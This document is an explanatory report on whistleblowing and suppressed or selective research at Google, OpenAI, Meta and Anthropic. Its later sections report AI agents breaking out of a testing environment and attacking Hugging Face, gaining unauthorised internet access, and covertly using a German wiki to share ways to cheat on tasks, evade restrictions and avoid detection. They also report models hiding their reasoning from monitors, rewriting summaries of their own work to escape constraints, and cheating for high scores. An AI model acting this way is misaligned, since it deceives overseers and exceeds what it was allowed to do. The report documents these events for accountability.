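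Google gave Chatterjee a written warning on 15 April 2021 for making "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct" in an unprofessional tone. It also accused him of calling the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", which he denies. Two months later, the Nature paper appeared without his team's results. Chatterjee alleges that its authors skipped Google's normal publication review before submitting it. If that is true, Google reviewed Gebru's criticism of language models more strictly than a favourable paper about its own technology co-written by its head of research.

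Chatterjee, some colleagues and outside scientists then wrote a rebuttal called "Stronger Baselines". A draft, later leaked, compared Google's reinforcement-learning method with RePlAce, an academic program, on public test designs. RePlAce produced 26% better wire length with about 100,000 times less computation. Simulated annealing also beat Google's method after running for six hours, even though Google's method had 48 hours of training on the same designs and six more hours of adjustment.

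One of the researchers, Amir Yazdanbakhsh, had earlier taken his name off the team's report on annealing at the request of his manager, who had co-written the Nature paper. Yazdanbakhsh asked to be an author again in June 2021 and wrote that he feared retaliation, according to an email Chatterjee quotes. Chatterjee alleges that Google later denied Yazdanbakhsh a promotion for spending time on the rebuttal.

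Google set up a committee to decide whether the rebuttal could be published. Its chairman reported, through other managers, to Dean, and Chatterjee objected that the committee was not independent. On 23 March 2022, the committee refused permission. Google told The New York Times that it had rigorously investigated the rebuttal's technical claims and that the rebuttal did not meet its standards for publication. It also said it stood by the Nature paper. Chatterjee's emails suggest that the committee wanted further experiments first. That can be a legitimate request, but he pointed out that the Nature paper would stand unchallenged in the meantime.

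He said he would take the matter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google dismissed him that month, according to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings*. The complaint gives the date as 23 May, which must be a mistake because he sued on 6 May. Google confirmed that it had "terminated [him] with cause" but would not elaborate, Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row* reported. Goldie and Mirhoseini rejected his allegations and accused him of a campaign of misinformation.

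Chatterjee is suing for wrongful termination and under California's whistleblower law. The latest reported step in the case came in July 2023, when a state judge tentatively rejected Google's request to dismiss those claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling did not establish that the Nature paper was fraudulent or that Google had punished a whistleblower.

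### What other engineers found

A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, rebuilt Google's method from the paper and the code Google had released, and reported in 2023 that the rebuilt method did not outperform existing techniques. Kahng had originally welcomed the research in a commentary for Nature.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the test was unfair because the group had skipped the preliminary training on other chips, used too little computing power, stopped some runs too early and chosen old designs. The San Diego researchers repeated the work and published new results in 2025. They added preliminary training and more computing power, dropped the older designs and used Google's code. They also completed the wiring so they could measure its length instead of estimating it. The table gives each alternative's wire length on three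 test designs as a percentage of the rebuilt method's, so a figure below 100% means the alternative needed less wire.

| Alternative to the rebuilt Google method | Ariane | Black Parrot | Mempool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial tool | 87% | 70% | 92% |
| Simulated annealing | 86% | 87% | 103% |
| Human engineers | 101% | 78% | 96% |
| Academic program | 110% | 81% | 101% |

The commercial tool needed less wire than the rebuilt method on all three designs, but the rebuilt method beat the academic program on two designs and annealing on one. These results undermine the claim that the method is generally superior, but they don't show that it is useless.

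They also leave open whether Google's version performs better on Google's chips. The company has used the method, now called AlphaChip, in designing its AI processors, but that does not prove that another tool would have done worse. Outsiders cannot check the original comparison because the chip designs and much of the training data are private. Google could largely resolve this by publishing its results on public designs, but it had not done so by 2026. No peer-reviewed independent study had reproduced the claimed advantage by then either.

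Nature attached a note to the paper in September 2023 warning readers that its editors were investigating concerns about the performance claims. Kahng's commentary was retracted that month, with a notice that new information about the methods had changed his assessment. A year later the journal removed the warning without explaining why and published an addendum from the original researchers. The addendum supplied missing details, including the starting positions of components, but not everything another team would need to repeat the work. The paper remains published. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean say that Nature found the fraud allegations without merit.

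### OpenAI's economic research

The accusations about OpenAI concern research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Four anonymous people told WIRED in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said at least two members of its economic research team had left partly because of this. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September after concluding that it had become hard to publish high-quality research there.

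In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm. WIRED learned of the message from its sources, and Cunningham declined to comment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

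In an internal reply obtained by WIRED, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that his view on hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them", but that OpenAI also had to "build the solutions" because it was putting AI into the world. His message does not forbid negative findings, but it could discourage them if managers expected a researcher who found job losses to propose a remedy before publishing, since measuring unemployment is a much smaller task than solving it. The quoted passages do not show whether managers imposed this condition.

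OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team's work covered disruption as well as benefits, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). OpenAI could have expanded its research and still suppressed some findings, and the same is true of Google and its 200 papers on responsible AI.

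Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control, according to Gizmodo. Lehane therefore has authority over the economists, and his responsibility for the company's public standing gives him a motive to prefer good news, though this doesn't show that he blocked anything.

Chatterji's team recently found that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day. An employer could use that time to produce more, or to produce the same amount with fewer people, so a government cannot tell from the figure alone whether to expect job losses. WIRED's sources cited the finding as an example of the positive work OpenAI preferred to publish. But a favourable result can be sound, and publishing it is not evidence that the company withheld an unfavourable one. If OpenAI published a study of job losses,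 that would be better evidence against the charge than more productivity figures.

A year earlier, Miles Brundage had complained under his own name about the constraints on publishing at OpenAI. He had led its policy research and then its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for AI that can match human abilities across most tasks. The economic researchers belonged to that team until they moved to Chatterji. In his October 2024 post *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that people reviewed OpenAI's work from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic important to him, and that the constraints had "become too much."

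Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of hiding a result. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of the company's policy. His reasons for leaving also included wanting more independence and feeling that he had done much of what he came to do, and he could not say which reason mattered most. Some press accounts left out these qualifications. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who commented on drafts of Brundage's post. OpenAI told Meyer that independent work would give Brundage a wider impact. The company had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, but he had not decided whether to accept, because they might compromise his independence.

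Meyer recalls that Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. The paper had already been published, so Altman had not suppressed it, but employees who heard about the rebuke could reasonably expect trouble over similar work.

Brundage's post makes it more plausible that OpenAI's review was burdensome before Cunningham left. It cannot corroborate the specific claim about negative economic findings, because Brundage named no such finding. The public accounts from WIRED's sources don't name one either, so outsiders can't judge the work any better than they can judge the papers that DeepMind reportedly blocked.

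### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025, former Meta researchers Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage made a more specific accusation, though not about AI evaluation. They told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's lawyers had shaped or blocked research on harm to children who used its virtual-reality products. Current and former employees also gave Congress internal documents. Sattizahn said that after an interview in Germany, a manager ordered researchers to delete a recording in which a teenager described adults sexually propositioning his brother, who was under ten. Meta denied suppressing research and said its critics had combined a few examples into a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022, and that privacy law could require it to delete data from children under 13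 if their parents had not consented. The law might justify deleting a child's personal details, but researchers could still have recorded the danger without identifying the family. Deleting evidence also does more lasting damage than blocking a paper, because nobody can re-examine the evidence later.

### How well documented are the four disputes?

The chip-design dispute has the best evidence that an unfavourable result existed, and the OpenAI dispute has the least.

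| Dispute | What outsiders can examine | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Stochastic Parrots" | The published paper and emails from Gebru and Dean | The confidential review and Gebru's conditions for staying |
| Chip design | The leaked rebuttal, emails quoted in a sworn complaint and independent tests | Google's private chip data and the committee's full reasoning |
| OpenAI's economic research | Quotations from Kwon's message and accounts from anonymous sources | Any identified paper or result that OpenAI refused |
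| Meta's virtual-reality research | Named witnesses' testimony and internal documents given to Congress | The interview recording that Sattizahn says Meta deleted |

There is less evidence about motive in all four cases. For example, the San Diego tests make Chatterjee's technical objections much more credible, but they cannot show why a Google committee rejected his paper. The committee's notes might show this if they record which experiments it wanted and whether it would have published the same conclusion once the authors had done them. The confidential review of "Stochastic Parrots" could show whether anyone at Google considered letting the authors add the missing citations.

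## What have employees said about safety tests and unreported incidents?

Employees have also complained about how AI companies test their models and respond when a test goes wrong. Most of these complaints are not about hiding results. The table sorts seven accounts by the alleged failure.

| Account | Failure alleged | Main evidence | Does it allege a withheld result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at OpenAI, 2024 | Test rushed | Anonymous employees and a partial admission by OpenAI | No |
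| GPT-4 in India, 2024 | Test begun without approval | A named former employee and a later admission by Microsoft | No |
| Robinson's essay on OpenAI, 2026 | Launches rushed | A named former employee | No |
| Microsoft's Copilot Designer, 2024 | Result ignored | A named employee and his letters | In part |
| Monitoring of tests at OpenAI, 2026 | Warning overruled | Emails seen by a newspaper and anonymous employees | No |
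| German wiki incident, 2026 | Incident disclosed late | Public website records, anonymous sources and OpenAI's acknowledgement | Yes |
| Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Troubling test results | More than two dozen anonymous sources | Not clearly |

### Rushed and premature tests

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new testing procedure in time for the May launch of its GPT-4o model. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

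OpenAI gave the Post two different answers, according to techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, a copy of an article from The Verge. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety. A second representative, whom the Post did not name, acknowledged that OpenAI had compressed the safety review into one week, called this "just not the best way to do it" and said the company was rethinking its approach.

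OpenAI therefore conceded that the timetable was short and disputed only its effect. A team can run every planned test in a week and still have little time to repeat a surprising result or argue about what it means. Readers could not judge the work until OpenAI published the full system card in August, almost three months after the launch.

Microsoft had set up a joint safety board with OpenAI to review new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that he had heard it did so without first getting the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased.

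Microsoft initially denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not approved them beforehand. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, which is usually weak evidence, but Microsoft confirmed his main point. However, his complaint was about a skipped approval, which does not show that Microsoft hid what the tests found.

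Two years later, David Robinson, who had led safety transparency at OpenAI, also complained of haste. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for assessing and limiting dangerous abilities in its models. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned in 2026 after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

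Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he considered necessary. He objected especially to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. He thought AI was no longer a product whose failures are small and reversible, for which this practice might be suitable. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his view that labs should "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports". Such places have several layers of protection, so one person's mistake does not cause a disaster.

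OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. But these pauses came after an internal model gained unauthorised internet access, so they are also consistent with Robinson's claim that the company acts once something has gone wrong.

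Few people could know better than Robinson whether OpenAI left unfavourable results out of its system cards, and the passages of his essay quoted in the press do not accuse it of that. This is only slight evidence in the company's favour, because he may still have owed it confidentiality and would have been criticising reports he had overseen himself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he said he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but thought that next to impossible at the pace OpenAI was moving. The quoted passages give an informed opinion of how OpenAI worked but reveal no hidden facts, so the essay is a public resignation rather than whistleblowing as this report uses the term.

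### Warnings that companies overruled

In late 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. The tool ran on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model. CNBC reported in March 2024 that the tool had given him sexualised images of women in violent scenes and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. Jones reported the problem inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI.

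Jones said he heard nothing back, so he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3 while it investigated. Microsoft's legal department told him to remove the letter, and he did. He then wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency. He told Khan that he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer from public use until it had better safeguards. Since Microsoft had refused, he wanted the company to at least warn users and change the Android app's rating, which presented the tool as suitable for all ages.

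Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns in line with its policies and had internal channels for reporting them. OpenAI had said in January that it investigated his report as soon as it arrived and found that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. After CNBC's article, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts that had produced the images.

Microsoft blocked those prompts, which made it hard to argue that Jones had found nothing. But it had not hidden how the tool behaved, because anyone with the app could try similar prompts. It came closer to suppression when it had him remove the letter, which took a warning away from the public. The risk of misuse could justify withholding a way to bypass the filter, but not the fact that the tool produced violent images. Jones's case is unusually well documented for an employee complaint because he signed and published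 his letters.

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees, who remain anonymous, had emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They wrote months before a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. According to the copy of the article in DT Next, the executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed.

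The Times wrote that the executives had ignored the employees, but it also reported the executives' answer, which shows that they received the warning and put the schedule first. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the concern never reached anyone with the power to act. The Times saw messages containing the warnings, so the evidence for them does not depend on the employees' memories. It did not name the executives, and readers cannot tell whether their full answer gave other reasons for continuing.

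Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was committed to safety, took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. His published comments do not dispute the emails. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit is a reason to check the newspaper's interpretation carefully, but it does not make the emails less authentic.

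OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack supports part of the employees' story. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report that the company released on 26 August. About a month before 27 June, an internal team had noticed models going online without permission. When a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Representative Greg Casar's letter to OpenAI (2026) adds that testing also continued after another alert on 5 July. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

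This admission shows that OpenAI missed warnings, but not that executives dismissed them to protect a launch date. On-call staff made the decision in June, perhaps without knowing about the earlier emails. Casar also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. He wrote on 2 September that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied the reports.

Neither employee is reported to have accused OpenAI of concealing a test result. But poor monitoring can limit what the public learns, because a company cannot report behaviour it failed to notice. According to the Times, a later review at OpenAI found several cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected at the time.

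### The German wiki incident

OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, used a little-used German website for programmers, DseWiki, as a message board. They shared ways to cheat on their tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and avoid detection. OpenAI noticed this but said nothing publicly until Reuters reported it on 4 September 2026, in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

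A group of outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August by searching the internet. That search was enough to show that the incident had happened. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it secret.

Public records suggest that someone at the company knew even earlier. The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. The most likely explanation is that staff found the activity and cut off the agents' access, although the test could have ended by coincidence. If OpenAI knew by 21 June,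 it waited almost eleven weeks.

Press accounts of the delay vary between "weeks" and "months", possibly in part because they refer to different people. For example, an engineer could have found the edits in June and a senior official could have heard about them in August. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 9 September) reported that the company had kept the activity quiet for months, as did *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), an article on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI has not given a date. It did not respond when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency* (2026).

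There is less agreement about whether anyone tried to stop the story from coming out. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine such behaviour more widely but met resistance from others inside the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was "false" that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, wrote that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet. She attributed this to the Reuters story, which describes resistance to a wider inquiry but does not mention such pressure on employees, so her claim needs another source.

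On 5 September, OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki incident in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed in full. OpenAI said it had treated the incident as misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. It had historically handled misalignment as a research question and described it in publications such as system cards, and it considered this case similar to others it had already shared. According to the statement, the Hugging Face attack was a security breach, so OpenAI followed its security procedure and went public the day after it started working with Hugging Face.

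OpenAI's label for an incident thus largely determined how soon the public heard about it. This is partly reasonable, because a stolen password needs urgent action and an odd research finding usually does not. But Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, told Satter and Seetharaman that its operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents and that OpenAI had not been in touch. The operator needed to know whose software was filling the site with messages, whether or not OpenAI had already published a similar finding.

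Most earlier misconduct by AI agents had come up in cybersecurity tests, where developers ask models to attack computer systems. In this case the agents were apparently looking up facts. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter that the wiki messages suggested such behaviour might not be confined to cybersecurity tests. By 9 September investigators had also found traces on more than ten other websites. Reuters could not verify every one and judged the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking in some respects.

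Whether OpenAI suppressed the incident depends on its motive. Reuters' two sources said officials kept quiet as executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, which could mean they were too busy or did not want a second scandal. OpenAI's explanation is that nobody thought the incident merited an announcement. No message from the person who made the decision is public.

By early September, OpenAI's silence was harder to explain as an oversight, because members of Congress had asked directly. After the July attack, Casar and Representative Pat Ryan asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, according to Nolan. Casar complained that a footnote in OpenAI's 31 August reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. The dates match the wiki incident, but they also match other events on OpenAI's own systems, so the footnote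 may not have referred to the wiki.

OpenAI probably broke no US law by waiting, since Nolan reports that no federal or state law required it to disclose such an incident. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. European rules give developers of the most powerful models up to 15 days to report serious incidents, and two days for the gravest. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either.

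The wiki was one of several incidents that the public learned about late. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an unnamed employee of the company who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". On 16 September OpenAI published six previously undisclosed reports of misalignment. In one case from April, agents told to use only local files put them on a public website. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates another case to October 2025, although OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says all six were observed in the previous six months. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had reported similar incidents months after they happened.

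According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI conceded that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could collect several cases in one report or add them to a new model's system card. Under a new procedure, any employee can flag an incident, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

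Complex cases go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. These include cases where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, so a repeat of the wiki incident could well be handled this way. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI would still decide whether and when to tell anyone else.

### Troubling tests of unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources also described tests in which the systems had been difficult or, at times, impossible to control.

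The sources linked part of the problem to reinforcement learning. Models trained this way can learn to cheat for high scores, and the sources said more capable models were better at it. Developers have tried to catch cheating by having models write out their reasoning, but this is less useful if the reasoning is incomplete or false. According to Daily Sabah, some insiders thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. They also discussed keeping future models for internal use only.

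An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model is not safe merely because nobody outside the company can use it, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold a model despite the expense, according to IBTimes UK. Infobae reports that the spokesperson also cited delays in training a recent model while the company strengthened its safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. It had announced on 18 November that it would demand stronger evidence during training that a model was behaving as intended. Neither company is reported to have disputed the accounts of the tests. IBTimes UK notes that the companies did not respond specifically to some employees' fears that executives would put profit before safety.

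Two dozen sources are more than most accounts of AI companies have, and these came from two competing firms, so it is very likely that serious worry was widespread among staff. The number of sources is weaker evidence about the tests themselves, because a person can be familiar with a debate without having seen the results, and several people may have heard about the same test from one colleague. It is unclear from the summaries how many sources had run a test or whether Axios saw any records.

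In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Infobae names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. Employees at both companies could therefore express general concern about AI under their own names with their bosses' support. But describing a particular test of an unreleased model meant sharing confidential information, which would explain why Axios' sources stayed anonymous.

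It is harder to say whether either company withheld a result, because a model that stays inside the company may not have a system card yet. OpenAI had also published some findings of the same kind. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable", meaning that people were less likely to notice misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. Blumenthal wrote in his letter that Astra had also shown signs of concealing its thinking when it knew it was being monitored. One of the six September reports was about an unreleased model that had rewritten summaries of its own work so that it could "disregard its normal constraints". OpenAI said it had found 27 instances of such editing.

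These publications make it less likely that OpenAI was trying to hide the general problem, but a newer model could still have done something much worse. The sources' claim that control was sometimes impossible sounds more serious than anything in those disclosures, but it could describe a model that ignored an instruction in a simulation, one that staff could not shut down, or something in between. An outsider would need to know which model was involved, what the testers had asked it to do and how it had escaped their control to judge how serious the claim is.

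## Can selective reporting be shown without an insider?

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI could check what Axios' sources said about unreleased models. Once a company releases a model and advertises its scores, outsiders can repeat the tests, as they did in April 2025 with Meta's Llama 4 models. An anonymous person who claimed to be an insider made the most serious accusation in that dispute, but outsiders made the best-supported one on their own.

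### The anonymous claim about test data

Meta released two of its Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April. The next day, someone claiming to work on generative AI at Meta wrote on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum in North America, that the model still lagged far behind the best open models after repeated training. According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the poster wrote that managers then suggested mixing test questions from various benchmarks into post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers. The poster also claimed to have handed in their resignation and asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report.

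A model that has trained on a test can repeat memorised answers, so its score no longer measures how well it handles new questions. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called the claim that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions "simply not true" and said "we would never do that". He attributed the models' uneven quality to online services that had not yet set them up properly.

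The post included no documents, and its author's identity is unverified. It also repeated a rumour that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of research, had announced her departure the week before, but she worked in a neighbouring division, thanked her managers warmly and promoted Llama 4 when it came out. Executives often leave politely whatever their reasons, so this is only weak evidence against the rumour.

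Independent test results do not settle the matter either. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Maverick scored 28.1% on the longest texts in a test of understanding long stories, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. A model that had memorised the famous tests would be expected to do badly on less familiar ones, but a model that is bad at long texts would also do badly on this one. Some low scores came from how the answers were graded. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", Scout rose from 36 to 43 points on its index, though Maverick gained only one point. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model a respectable 15th of the 101 that Epoch AI was tracking at the time of release.

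A more direct check would be to write new questions as hard as those in a public benchmark and compare the model's scores on both sets. A large drop on the new questions would suggest that the old ones were in the training data. It would not show that anyone put them there on purpose, because benchmark questions also circulate on the web, where developers collect training text. Meta's description of its pretraining data, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, lists publicly available data, licensed data and material from Meta's products. Pretraining is the first stage of training, whereas the accusation concerned post-training.

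### The ranked model and the released model

LMArena runs a public leaderboard called Chatbot Arena, which rates models using visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. When Meta launched its Maverick model, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put Maverick second, and attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version".

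Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher who worked at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out on the Monday after the launch that the version ranked on LMArena was not the one people could download. He called the advertised results "fake", though he thought the released model "quite smart". Ethan Mollick, a business professor, compared answers from the two versions and found them quite different. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the ranked version's contests, in which it tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, that version fell from second to fifth. LMArena also tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

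In Meta's partial defence, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled this one "Experimental", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta did not tell readers that the downloadable model would perform differently. LMArena said in a statement that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

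Outsiders proved within a week that Meta had reported selectively, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, confirmed the main fact later that month. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that would come near the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version had no such tuning. He offered this as a reason to distrust leaderboards, but it is also an admission that the advertised rating belonged to a model that customers could not download.

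### Twenty-seven private variants

Before the launch, Meta had also tested many unnamed versions on the same site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several datasets covering about two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. To count private versions, they gathered about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, all in March, and ten to Google. A separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had 16 more from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found no private versions from academic labs.

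Developers saw the scores of their private versions and could withdraw any they disliked. A company could therefore test many versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the others unreported. Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores, so they could show that Meta had this opportunity, but not how it chose which version to release or what it gained.

Several Cohere employees helped write *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Cohere is a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses that a disappointing experience there prompted the study. This commercial interest is a reason to check the work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, later accepted the paper. In its reply, LMArena disputed several other figures but not the count of 27.

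In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the system could handle, and that it had tested nine versions for Cohere since January 2025. It also argued that helping developers find their best model was a good thing.

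The leaderboard's operator had first answered that it published a score only for the model a developer released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that this did not address the central problem, since a company could still test dozens of versions and release only the one that scored best. The rule had also failed in its best-known case, when an experimental version of Meta's Maverick model appeared on the leaderboard although Meta had not released it.

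Private testing also gives a developer data. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture in which 70% of the examples came from the leaderboard. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this is weak evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. Training a model on the kind of request that voters make is different from having it memorise test answers, but it can also raise a score without making the model better at other work.

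### How much can the best of 27 scores mislead?

Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating equals the true rating plus a random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, σ, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 2.0σ too high on average. If σ is 10 rating points, a company that publishes only the highest rating will overstate the true rating by about 20 points on average. Publishing the lowest of five failure rates improved Norvane's figure in the same way.

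The gain grows slowly as the number of versions rises. With σ at 10 points, it averages about 6 points for two versions, 15 for ten and 22 for fifty. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit of, for example, three versions at a time, which would reduce the gain to about 8 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 20 points higher than another wins only about 53% of contests against it. But many models have nearly equal ratings, so a small gain can move a model up several places.

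Errors may also be correlated, for example because the same unusual group of voters judged all the versions in one week. Choosing the highest score gains nothing from an error that raises every score equally. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain becomes 2.0σ√(1 − ρ). With σ still at 10, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the gain from 20 points to about 14, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to about 6.

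The versions may also differ in quality, in which case the highest score partly reflects a better model. If their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, as large as the measurement error, the highest score will exceed the average version's true rating by about 28 points, 14 from real quality and 14 from luck. Meta was preparing both Scout and Maverick, so its 27 versions may not all have been candidates for the same product, which would mean fewer candidates for each.

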